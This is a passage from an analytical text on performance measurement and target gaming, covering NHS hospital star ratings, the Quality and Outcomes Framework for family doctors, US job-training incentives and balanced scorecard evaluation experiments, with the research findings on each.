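Most of the key targets for hospitals concerned waiting times, and the quality of treatment counted for much less, although the ratings nominally covered a lot of work. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. They also point out that the high death rate in children's heart surgery at Bristol in the 1990s, which became a national scandal, would not have hurt the hospital's rating.

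Ambulance services show how much the weight on an indicator matters. From 1996 they had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but managers had little to fear from missing it until the government made it a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03. In 1999–2000, some trusts managed only 40 percent. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst trust reported nearly 70 percent.

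Hospitals reported large improvements too. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more people were using the departments. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission.

### How some trusts met the targets

Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was false. Normally, the number of calls answered falls slightly and fairly smoothly with each successive minute. Some trusts' figures spiked at the eight-minute limit and then dropped suddenly. The health service inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

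Ambulance trusts also had some freedom over what to count. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 to over 50 percent, and the rules left it unclear when the clock should start. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. A trust that did this could meet its 75 percent target while its rural patients waited longer.

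Doctors in emergency departments reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some hospitals also kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. This improved the hospitals' figures but made the ambulances unavailable for other emergencies. The ambulance service had its own target, but hospital managers were not judged on it.

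Auditors found similar problems in waiting lists for planned treatment. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some cases involved junior staff following incorrect procedures, while others looked deliberate. In 2002, the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

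The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from effort diversion. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this was probably an undercount.

Bevan and Hood conclude that a "significant minority" of organizations gamed the targets, from 7 to 33 percent in the studies they cite. They define gaming broadly, to include effort diversion and misrepresentation. The range is a poor estimate of how common gaming was, because inspectors and auditors checked different things at different trusts. Much of the data came from the organizations under assessment, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood suspect that central government preferred not to investigate closely, since it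 too benefited from the reported improvements.

A survey of emergency patients provides a rough check on the official figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported dealing with 96 percent of patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if they make similar mistakes every year, the rise still suggests a real improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures imply.

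### Did waiting times really fall?

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) estimates the effect of England's published ratings and sanctions on waits for planned admissions by comparing England with Scotland, which had no similar system. The two countries had followed similar policies until Scotland took control of its own health care in 1999. From 2000, England lowered its maximum permitted wait in stages, from 18 months towards six, and threatened managers who failed to meet it, while Scotland kept a weakly enforced 12-month guarantee.

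For the share of patients waiting longer than a given time, the estimate is

(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

This removes any constant difference between the countries and any trend they share. It gives the effect of the English policy only if the two countries would have changed by similar amounts without it. Propper and colleagues found no significant difference between the two countries' trends before 1999.

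The countries' published figures are difficult to compare because Scotland's left out patients who had turned down an appointment, patients with conditions of low clinical priority, and several other groups. In December 2002, these exclusions removed 28 percent of the people waiting. Scotland then appeared to have almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, although it would have missed its own target under the English rules. Flattering definitions can evidently survive even where missing a target brings little punishment.

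Propper and colleagues therefore used three sets of data: the waiting lists with and without the excluded Scottish patients, and records of people discharged from hospital. Neither government used the discharge records to check performance against the targets, so managers had less reason to distort them. All three sources pointed the same way. The discharge records and the more cautious waiting-list comparison gave these estimates:

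| Length of wait | Fall in England relative to Scotland | As a share of the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 months | About 6 percentage points | About 20% |
| Over 9 months | About 4 percentage points | About 35% |
| Over 12 months | 2 to 3 percentage points | About 60% |

The estimates generally became smaller when Propper and colleagues adjusted for health spending, staffing or the population's health, but they still favoured England. This is good evidence that the fall in waiting times was not just a product of altered lists. It is not conclusive, because the discharge records leave out anyone who came off a waiting list without treatment, so improper removals would not show up. About 15 percent of the people leaving English lists each quarter had not been treated.

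The study can't separate the effects of the targets, sanctions and publicity, since England introduced them together. It also couldn't test whether hospitals had neglected other work. Propper and colleagues valued the reduction in waits beyond six months at about £58 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the NHS budget, without counting any gains for people with shorter waits. Their estimate also leaves out any harm to patients like those at the eye clinic, so it doesn't show whether the policy was worthwhile.

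### Did emergency departments neglect other care?

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for this kind of harm from the four-hour emergency target. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006, they tested for neglect of unmeasured work and gaming of the measured waits. Waits improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

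Kelman and Friedman's finding counts against the view that the target caused widespread harm, at least on the outcomes they could measure. It doesn't contradict the reports of cancelled operations and queuing ambulances, because a few hospitals can use a harmful tactic without detectably changing the national results.

A later study by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that the target changed medical decisions and that patients still benefited. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* describes the study. The target required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours, later reduced to 95 percent. The researchers used the bunching of departures around the four-hour limit to estimate how long patients would have stayed without it.

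According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which was costly. Deaths fell by 14 percent. The researchers compared patients with different needs and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and found "strongly suggestive evidence" that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

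A cluster of patients leaving just before four hours is therefore a sign that staff were responding to the target, but not necessarily that patients were worse off. Patients in an emergency department seem to benefit a great deal from speed. At the eye clinic, however, seeing new patients sooner took appointments away from existing patients who needed them to save their sight.

### Job training in the United States

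American officials also used indicators to manage training for disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The programme rewarded local training centres for results such as the share of trainees who had jobs when they left. The programme was meant to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without training, which is much harder to observe.

Centres had some freedom over when to record a trainee's exit. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that centres timed these exits to improve their results for the year. Suppose a centre needs 60 percent of its leavers to have jobs, and 58 of the 100 trainees ready to leave have them. By keeping four of the jobless trainees on its books until next year, it can report 58 out of 96, or 60.4 percent, without teaching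 anyone anything more. If the centre has no chance of reaching its target this year, it benefits from recording all the jobless trainees' exits now, so that they don't count against next year's results.

This particular trick leaves traces in the dates, but researchers can't see most of the ways in which people exploit an indicator. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed a test that does not require them to know the trick in advance:

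1. Find a measure that officials recorded for some time before they began to reward it.
2. Obtain a separate estimate of the true goal, in this case the trainees' earnings gains.
3. Calculate how closely the measure and the goal moved together before the reward.
4. Repeat the calculation for the period after the reward began.
5. Compare the two results. A weaker association after the reward suggests that people have found ways to raise the measure without serving the goal.

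Courty and Marschke found evidence of distortion in a public-sector organization. An earlier version of their paper, *A General Test of Gaming*, likewise used the correlation before and after a measure's activation.

The association weakens because, once the reward begins, some centres use tricks much more than others, for reasons unrelated to how well they train people. Suppose a measure of training starts out as good as the indicator in the earlier hospital example, which had a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. The centres' true earnings gains have a variance of 4, and the measure's errors have a variance of 1. If differences in the use of tricks add a variance of 3 to the measure, the correlation falls to √(4/8), or 0.71.

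The test can miss distortion if every centre uses the same trick to the same extent, because all their scores rise equally and the correlation stays at 0.89. It can also give a false alarm. If the centres become more similar in quality, as the hospitals did, the correlation falls without any gaming, and changes in the economy can lower it too. When *Testing for distortions in performance measures* applied the method to measures of company profit, it therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, as Propper and colleagues did for Scotland.

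A service may also score well on a measure that had little connection to the goal. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that JTPA's short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to trainees' long-run gains. A trainee who leaves with a good job might have found one anyway, so a centre can score well by accepting people who need little help. Heckman and colleagues found that centres responded to the standards, but estimated that such selective recruitment had little effect on the programme's efficiency.

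### NHS league tables since 2025

England began publishing league tables of NHS trusts in 2025, under a system called the NHS Oversight Framework. It is again a composite of many indicators, but it combines them more evenly than the star ratings did. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* sets out the method:

1. Each metric receives a score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).
2. The trust's overall score is the plain average of these. The only exception to equal weighting is that three infection rates count together as one metric.
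3. Fixed cut-offs turn the average into one of four segments. Segment 1 is below 1.94, segment 2 runs from 1.94 to 2.33, segment 3 from 2.34 to 2.77, and segment 4 is anything higher.
4. A trust with a financial deficit can't be placed above segment 3, however good its other results.

The segment influences how closely NHS England supervises a trust and whether it intervenes or grants extra freedoms. Trusts are ranked by segment first and average score second, according to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* page on the league tables. A trust in deficit therefore ranks below every segment 2 trust of its type, even if its average score is better. The deficit rule gives finance much more influence than equal weighting suggests. The key targets dominated the star ratings in a similar way.

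Some of the scoring rules could also produce threshold effects. On metrics with a set standard, every trust that meets the standard usually scores 1, while the best trust that misses it scores 2. Suppose a trust has 20 metrics and an average score of 2.36, which puts it in segment 3. If it narrowly missed one standard and scored 2 on that metric, a tiny improvement would lower that score to 1 and its average to 2.31, enough for segment 2. It would gain nothing by improving further on that metric.

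Missing data could help a trust even more, because NHS England leaves a metric out of the average if a trust submits no data for it. If the same trust scored 4 on one metric and stopped reporting it, its average would fall to 2.27. This would be risky, because NHS England investigates gaps in reporting and publishes an explanation if they change a trust's score meaningfully.

NHS England also publishes some "contextual" metrics that don't affect the segments. It leaves certain patient-safety figures unscored because a high number of reported incidents may mean staff are more open, and rewarding low numbers could discourage reporting. In the first year, most of the unscored metrics concerned population health, prevention and health inequalities, according to the *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26*. The unscored metrics could serve as held-out measures, but they also cover work that trusts might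 neglect in favour of scored work.

Movements between segments are a poor guide to whether care has changed. *38 trusts move league table segment*, in the health managers' trade journal HSJ, reported that 38 trusts changed segment in the second quarter of 2025–26, although very few had a significant change in their score. NHS England advises against using such moves to judge improvement. According to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026), in November 2026 the Health Foundation, a research charity, identified five problems with the tables and called for a simpler and more consistent method.

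These criticisms concern how the tables are built, and there is much less evidence about how trusts have responded. The government wanted emergency departments to deal with 78 percent of patients within four hours by March 2026. The figure was 72.5 percent in January, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show*, and 77.1 percent in March, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak*. The March figure was the highest since July 2021, despite record attendance.

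Waits may have improved just before the deadline because hospitals made a temporary effort, as some did under the star ratings. But waits also often ease after midwinter, and hospitals may have become faster for reasons unrelated to the tables. Monthly averages can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need the distribution of individual waits around four hours, and data on patients' outcomes and on care that the framework doesn't score.

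## Did paying British family doctors by indicator harm unrewarded care?

Researchers studying hospital targets could usually say little about neglected care because they had no consistent data on it. Britain's family doctors offer a better test because many practices had kept electronic records of tests, prescriptions and vaccinations for several years before the government began to pay for some of that work, so researchers could follow both the paid and the unpaid parts from before the change.

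The payments came through the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the NHS introduced across the UK in April 2004. Up to 25 percent of a family doctor's income depended on 146 indicators. Of these, 76 were clinical: 10 for keeping registers of patients with particular diseases, 56 for processes such as taking measurements and prescribing drugs, and 10 for intermediate outcomes such as controlled blood pressure. The other 70 covered the organization of the practice and patients' experience. The designers included a wide range of indicators partly to keep doctors from focusing on a few activities, according to Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*.

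Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, report that the scheme raised the average income of non-salaried doctors by £23,000 a year, from about £75,000.

### How practices earned points

Each indicator carried a number of points. A practice earned none of them until it met the target for a minimum share of its eligible patients, usually 40 percent, and it earned nothing more beyond an upper threshold. In between, points rose in a straight line. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the formula:

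points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

Suppose an indicator for controlled blood pressure is worth 20 points, with thresholds of 40 and 90 percent. A practice has 200 eligible patients and meets the target for 140 of them, or 70 percent. It earns (70 − 40)/(90 − 40) × 20 = 12 points. In 2007 each point was worth £125, before adjustments for the size of the practice and how common the disease was among its patients, so the payment would be about £1,500. One more patient with controlled blood pressure would add £25. Below 40 percent or above 90, an extra patient would add nothing.

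Doctors could also use "exception reporting" to remove patients from the calculation if they judged an indicator inappropriate for them, for instance because the patient was terminally ill, could not tolerate the drug or had refused it. Without this rule, a doctor would lose money by respecting a refusal.

### What happened to 42 activities

Doran and colleagues analysed the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They started with 428 possible indicators of good care and discarded most, including any for which the medical evidence, the coding or the supply of laboratory data had changed substantially during the study. That left 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not. The unrewarded activities included testing the thyroid function of patients with dementia and prescribing bone-strengthening drugs for osteoporosis.

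Doran and colleagues excluded patients from an unrewarded measure if the scheme paid for the same test because of another condition they had. For example, a patient with both high blood pressure and heart disease did not count towards the unrewarded measure of cholesterol testing in high blood pressure, because the scheme already paid for testing her cholesterol on account of her heart disease.

For each activity, they projected the trend from 2000–1 to 2002–3 forward and compared it with what doctors recorded once the payments began. They left 2003–4 out of the trend because practices already knew the upcoming targets by then. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

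| Activities | Number | Gap in first year (2004–5) | Gap in third year (2006–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Rewarded prescribing | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The recording of patients' smoking status improved most. In 2002–3, practices had an up-to-date smoking record for 34.7 percent of patients who had had a stroke or a mini-stroke. By 2004–5 they had one for 86.0 percent, compared with the 51.4 percent predicted from the earlier trend. Asking about smoking is easy, and the practices supplied the data. It may be that some doctors started asking and others only started writing down the answer.

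Rewarded care then levelled off. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices had finished tidying up their records, had reached the limit of what they could achieve, or had relaxed because most had passed the upper thresholds and could earn no more.

For the unrewarded activities, the first-year gaps were too small to distinguish from chance, but by the third year both groups were significantly below their projections. Most of this care was still improving. The average for unrewarded measurement rose by 6.3 points between the scheme's first and third years, but the earlier trend implied a larger rise.

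Results for individual activities also varied widely around the averages. Seven of the nine unrewarded measurement activities ended significantly below projection, but doctors weighed 76.7 percent of patients with osteoarthritis, compared with a projected 69.5 percent. Among the ten prescribing activities, four were significantly below projection and one, avoiding antibiotics for coughs, ear infections and similar complaints, was above it. Doctors had been getting slightly worse at this before 2003, and the projection extended that decline.

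### How far to trust the projections

The finding of harm depends on what doctors would have done without the scheme, which is hard to know. For example, the share of patients with heart disease who had a blood sugar record rose from 27.5 percent in 2000–1 to 52.6 percent in 2002–3. A straight line through those figures would pass 100 percent by 2006–7. Doran and colleagues instead used a logit scale, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100 so that projections stay within that range. Their projection for 2006–7 was still 95.5 percent, compared with an actual figure of 85.9 percent.

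The size of the shortfall depends a good deal on the method. Subtraction gives 9.6 points, but the published estimate, calculated on the logit scale, is 5.0. A rough projection on the logit scale from the three yearly averages alone gives about 90 percent, which would also roughly halve the 9.6-point shortfall.

This indicator counts anyone with a blood sugar record at any time since diagnosis, so a practice can raise its figure only by testing patients who still have no record. Based on the published percentages, about 21 percent of those patients gained a record in 2002–3, 31 percent in each of the next two years, 22 percent in 2005–6 and 21 percent in 2006–7. These estimates are approximate because people joined and left the register. By this measure, doctors were no slower in 2006–7 than just before the payments were announced, but they had fewer patients left to test.

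The results for other activities look more like neglect. One measure was the share of patients with peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) who had had a cholesterol test in the previous 15 months. It rose from 36.6 to 48.1 percent in the first year of the scheme, but by only 5.6 points over the next two years. That left it at 53.7 percent, 10 points below projection and well short of any natural ceiling. Gains in osteoporosis treatment also slowed, from about 6.6 points a year to 3.7, although that slowdown began in 2003–4, before any payments.

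By 2006–7, six of the 23 rewarded activities had also fallen below projection. One was cholesterol testing in diabetes, where practices reached 92.8 percent and the earlier trend implied 96.3. Doctors were still doing this test and being paid for it, so either the trend could not have continued or practices saw no reason to go past the upper threshold. The first explanation would apply equally to unrewarded care.

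Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years of data to predict the third, and found only small errors. This supports forecasts one year ahead, but the main result relies on a forecast four years ahead. They could not compare practices inside and outside the scheme, because it began everywhere at once. The 5.6-point shortfall therefore probably overstates the neglect, though the peripheral arterial disease figures make it hard to believe there was none.

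### What later studies add

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete summary of the evidence. It covers 30 studies, 11 of which had enough data to calculate changes against earlier trends. One year after a payment began, recorded quality was a median of 6.1 percentage points above trend, and 74 of 83 indicators had improved. After three years the median gain was 0.7 points, with 40 of 72 indicators above trend.

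For unrewarded care, the median change was zero after one year and −1.9 points after three. These figures come from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so they don't independently support the earlier finding. The reviewers found only one usable set of unrewarded indicators in twenty years of research on the scheme.

If improvement would have slowed anyway, the projections were too high, and the scheme raised rewarded care by more than 0.7 points and damaged unrewarded care by less than 1.9. Ho and colleagues left out the three-year estimate for 11 indicators because the trend implied more than 100 percent, but the projections for the other indicators could still be too high.

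Some of the evidence concerns work that no clinical indicator covered. A survey found that, after the scheme began, patients were slightly less likely to see the same doctor at each visit. In interview studies, many practice staff said they gave less attention to unrewarded care and to the concerns patients brought. But some studies found "halo effects": when doctors were paid to record risk factors or give smoking advice for one group of patients, there were also improvements for groups that brought no payment. Doctors who have learned to ask some patients about smoking can easily ask others. Effort diversion and these spillovers can happen in the same practice, so an average effect near zero may conceal both.

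The effects on health are uncertain. By the third year, emergency admissions for the conditions in the scheme had fallen by about 8 percent relative to other admissions, although other policies had similar aims. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than expected from a comparison with other countries.

### What happened when the payments stopped

Removing a payment gives a cleaner test than introducing one, because recorded care had usually been steady beforehand, so the result depends less on extending a steep trend. Ho and colleagues found that, across 31 indicators, recorded quality fell by a median of 10.7 points one year after payments were withdrawn and 12.8 points after three years.

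Two large English studies seem to contradict each other on whether performance falls when payment for an indicator stops. Kontopantelis and colleagues used data from 644 practices to examine eight indicators that the NHS had withdrawn, two in 2006 and six in 2011. Performance hardly changed. Among the six withdrawn in 2011, the only significant fall was in cholesterol testing for heart disease, by 1.2 points. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 indicators withdrawn in 2014 at 2,819 practices. All 12 fell within a year. Records of lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62.3 points, while six indicators that still carried payments changed little.

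Much of the difference comes from what the scheme still rewarded. After 2011 it no longer paid practices for measuring diabetic patients' blood pressure, but it still paid for controlling it and counted a patient with no measurement as a failure, so practices had to keep measuring. Withdrawing an overlapping indicator therefore changed their incentives little. The one partial exception, flu vaccination for asthma patients, shows that some habits do survive the loss of payment. Asthma stopped earning points for vaccination in 2006. About two-thirds of these patients were too young to qualify by age and had no other condition for which practices were paid to vaccinate them. Six years later, the vaccination rate among asthma patients had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points.

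A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the sudden falls. In 2014 the NHS removed 40 indicators worth 35 percent of the scheme's payments but moved most of the funds into payments per registered patient, according to *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK*.

But a drop in recorded care does not always mean that patients received less care. Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 but kept collecting the data for three years, so Morales, Minchin and colleagues could compare Scotland with England in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023). The size of each fall depended heavily on how information entered the patient's record. The table shows their one-year results beside those of the 2018 study, which had no comparison country.

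| How the record is made | Example | Fall after one year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ticks a box | Lifestyle advice, high blood pressure (England) | 62.3 |
| Doctor ticks a box | Mental health care plan (Scotland) | 31.0 |
| Doctor types in a reading | Blood pressure control, high blood pressure (Scotland) | 10.5 |
| Laboratory sends the result | Thyroid test, underactive thyroid (England) | 12.1 |
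| Laboratory sends the result | Blood sugar below a set level, diabetes (Scotland) | 3.2 |
| Software logs the prescription | Drugs to prevent clots, heart disease (Scotland) | 0.8 (not significant) |

Recorded care can fall without actual care falling, because a doctor can advise a patient to exercise without ticking the box, or write a blood pressure reading in the free-text notes, where the indicator doesn't count it. Morales and colleagues therefore relied most on prescriptions and blood sugar results, and concluded that ending the scheme probably had small negative effects on actual care. The fall in thyroid tests is harder to dismiss as a change in recording, because a doctor can't easily order one without leaving a record. Martin Roland, a researcher on both studies, argued in Isles (2018), *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, that the smaller falls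 in core clinical work were real and that the huge falls in recorded advice should be interpreted more cautiously.

Even a real fall in testing may do no harm. Andrew Green of the British Medical Association's GP Committee told the magazine Pulse that the scheme had paid doctors to do some work every year that patients needed less often, so in his view part of the earlier gain was waste.

These studies lack the most direct evidence on diversion. If payments had drawn effort away from unrewarded care, some of that effort should have returned when the payments ended. Morales and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on unrewarded activities in Scotland.

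### Leaving patients out of the count

Practices could also raise their scores by changing which patients counted. In the example above, the practice meets its target for 140 of 200 patients and earns 12 points. If it brings another 20 patients' blood pressure under control, it reaches 80 percent and earns 16 points. If it instead declares 25 of the untreated patients unsuitable, it also reaches 80 percent (140 of 175) and earns the same 16 points for much less work.

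*Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) used data on individual practices and found that differences in exception rates, both between and within practices, suggested gaming, as did differences in reported disease rates. The differences within practices are stronger evidence, because one practice may simply have frailer patients than another.

The evidence on reported disease rates is harder to judge. A practice earned more per point if it had more cases of a disease, so the scheme rewarded doctors for finding cases. That would help people with undiagnosed high blood pressure, but a practice could also gain by adding doubtful or very mild cases whose targets were easy to meet.

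High exception rates don't prove dishonesty. In 2005–6, practices excluded an average of 3 percent of patients from indicators for measurement and 13 percent from indicators for treatment. A gap is to be expected, since many more patients are unsuited to a particular drug than to having their blood pressure taken. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found another sign of gaming. The blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those from other times of the year, and sat at the payment target.

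### The scheme in 2026/27

England still runs the Framework in a smaller form, with 582 points, 437 for clinical work and 145 for public health. Practices can now earn points for controlling cholesterol in peripheral arterial disease, where testing had lagged noticeably when it was unrewarded. Recording smoking status, the easiest gain of 2004, still carries 25 points.

One new indicator bundles eight yearly checks for people with diabetes, including weight, blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney tests and a foot examination. A patient counts only if she has had all eight. The indicator carries 10 points, with thresholds of 35 and 75 percent. The thresholds are low because it is hard to complete all eight checks. If a practice carried out each check for 90 percent of its patients and the gaps fell at random, only 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, would have the full set, and the practice would earn 2 points.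 In reality the same patients tend to miss several checks, so the share with the full set would be higher.

The bundle prevents a practice from making up for skipped foot examinations by weighing more people. This matters because foot examinations take time, and in Scotland their recorded rate was 22.8 points lower than expected three years after payment ended. But a bundle also makes some patients more profitable than others. A patient who has had seven of the eight checks needs only one more to count, so a practice short of time has a reason to leave patients who have had none until last.

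NHS England has also begun to pay for improvement, though only on three childhood vaccination indicators. A practice now receives either its points under the ordinary thresholds or its points for improving on its own average from the previous two years, whichever is higher. For the first dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the ordinary payment starts at 86 percent coverage. Payment for improvement starts at a gain of 5 percentage points and reaches its maximum at a gain of 23. A practice that moves from 50 to 60 percent would once have earned nothing, but now earns (10 − 5)/(23 − 5) × 18 = 5 points. A practice that goes from 90 to 96 percent earns all 18 points under the ordinary thresholds and would get only 1 for its improvement.

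Unlike the old formula, this gives practices far below the threshold a reason to try. Practices can't lower this year's baseline, because the two years that set it are over. But if NHS England recalculates the baseline every year, the ratchet effect of the Soviet plan could return.

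## Do evaluators use every measure on a balanced scorecard?

The Quality and Outcomes Framework converts each indicator into points by a formula, so nobody can overlook one. Many firms instead give a supervisor the figures and ask for an overall rating of a manager. An indicator's effective weight is then how much the rating changes when the indicator does, regardless of the weight the firm intended.

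Advocates of the balanced scorecard want each division to choose measures that suit its own strategy. The scorecards of two divisions in one firm therefore usually contain both common measures, which every division reports, and unique measures, which only one reports. A chain growing by opening shops might report the share of sales from new shops, which would not apply to a division without any. In *The balanced scorecard*, Lipe and Salterio (2000) tested whether people who rate managers use both kinds of measure.

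### The two clothing divisions

The 58 participants, all MBA students, played a senior executive at a clothing company and rated the managers of two divisions, RadWear and WorkWear. RadWear sold to urban teenagers through shops, and planned to open more of them and stock more brands. WorkWear sold uniforms to businesses through sales visits, and was adding a catalogue and some men's uniforms. The students read about both strategies before they saw any figures.

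Each scorecard had 16 measures, four in each of the usual categories, and in every category two were common and two unique. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, reused the case and list all the measures. These are some of them:

| Category | Common to both | Unique to RadWear | Unique to WorkWear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Return on sales | Sales from new stores | Catalogue sales |
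| Customer | Repeat sales | Mystery shopper rating | Referrals per month |
| Internal processes | Average markdowns | Major brands per store | Orders filled within a week |
| Learning and growth | Training hours per employee | Average tenure of sales staff | Sales managers with MBAs |

Both divisions beat all their targets in every version of the case, but Lipe and Salterio varied which division beat them by more. On the common measures, the stronger division beat its targets by about 10.6 percent on average and the weaker one by about 6.5 percent. RadWear was stronger on these measures in half of the versions and WorkWear in the other half. The unique measures varied in the same way but independently of the common ones, which made four versions, and each student saw one.

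The students rated a manager more highly when the common measures favoured his division, but the unique measures had no detectable effect. A RadWear manager who was well ahead on new stores and brands, his division's two goals, was not rated detectably higher for it.

With 58 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect. But the students did respond to equally slight differences on the common measures, so carelessness alone wouldn't explain the result. They weren't simply favoring financial figures either, because six of the eight common measures were non-financial. Taylor (2004), summarizing the paper for an accounting website, incorrectly treats the common measures as the financial ones.

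### Why common measures get more attention

Lipe and Salterio based their prediction on research into how people compare options. Gagne and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Slovic and MacPhillamy, which found that people comparing options in non-business settings gave little or no weight to information they had about only one option.

Common measures are much easier to compare. If RadWear's repeat sales are 12 percent above target and WorkWear's are 7 percent above, the evaluator can subtract one from the other. To use RadWear's mystery shopper rating, she must first decide how impressive it is, and then how it compares with WorkWear's referrals. Lipe and Salterio expected the bias toward common measures to appear even when evaluators rate each division separately.

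Some extra weight on common measures is reasonable, because comparing two divisions can remove the luck they share. Suppose a manager's result on a common measure equals her performance plus two kinds of luck. One kind, such as a mild winter, affects both divisions equally and has a variance of 3. The other is her own and has a variance of 1, so the total variance from luck is 4. Subtracting the other division's result cancels the shared luck but adds the other manager's own luck, which also has a variance of 1, so the total falls to 2.

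Assuming both kinds of measure respond equally to equally valuable work and the manager's risk aversion is 1, the formula for a single noisy measure gives a best rate of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, for the comparison. The best rate is 1/(1 + 4), or 1/5, for a unique measure that is as noisy as the common one but can't be compared with anything. This difference would justify an evaluator in giving the common measure somewhat more weight, but not in ignoring the unique one.

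*A note on the judgmental effects of the balanced scorecard's information organization* (2002), a second study by the same two researchers, examined the effect of the four headings. Evaluators saw the measures either grouped under the headings or in a plain list. When several good or several bad results fell under the same heading, evaluators who saw the grouped version gave them less weight, apparently because they thought the results partly repeated one another.

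Discounting measures that move together under one heading can be sensible, because it avoids counting the same work twice, as the district did when the test and the essay both rewarded spelling. But repeat sales and a mystery shopper's rating can move together because a division has improved at two different things, in which case discounting them loses information. Adding a fifth measure under the customer heading may also hardly increase the weight on customers, because evaluators already treat the first four as versions of one result.

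### Attempts to correct the bias

Evaluators might ignore unique measures because they don't want to do the extra work, or because they don't trust figures that only one division produces. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004) tested a remedy for each in *The balanced scorecard*. They told some evaluators they would have to justify their ratings to a superior, and gave some an independent assurance report on the quality of the measures. Either remedy increased the use of unique measures.

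Evaluators may also fail to see why an unfamiliar measure matters. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, compared measures that were linked to a division's strategy with measures that were not. When evaluators had detailed information about the strategy, they relied more on the linked measures than on the common ones. Without that information, they relied more on the common measures, so choosing measures that fit the strategy was not enough.

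Explaining the strategy to evaluators doesn't make them use every unique measure, however. Banker and colleagues found that evaluators still generally relied more on common measures than on unique ones. The later experiments in *The Balanced Scorecard: The Effect of Strategy Information on Performance Evaluation Judgments* also found this bias when evaluators knew the strategy but only some of the measures were linked to it.

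In a third approach, Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004) had people score each measure separately and then combined the scores mechanically (*Debiasing Balanced Scorecard Evaluations*). A review, *Preventing Bias in the Balanced Scorecard Implementation for Performance Assessment*, reports that this reduced the bias. Evaluators still judge how good a mystery shopper rating is, but they no longer have to hold 16 results in mind while deciding how much each should count.

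The firm must then choose the weights itself, or evaluators will apply their own. Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, found that managers given a scorecard without weights did this, and were unlikely to use all of the measures. Their decisions did not always match the factors they had named as important at the start, so asking evaluators which measures they use may not reveal which ones affect their decisions.

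### Experiments that found no bias

Gagne and colleagues suspected that Lipe and Salterio's students had ignored the unique measures because the differences were small and no division missed a target. In their version, each set of measures was either 20 percent above target or 20 percent below. Of the 40 students who took part, 38 gave usable answers. The table shows the average ratings they gave, out of 100.

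| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

On average, the unique measures changed the rating by 13.5 points (p = 0.004). The common measures changed it by 8.7 points, but the evidence for that effect is weaker (p = 0.056). The study is too small to establish that the unique measures mattered more, but it does show that the students used them.

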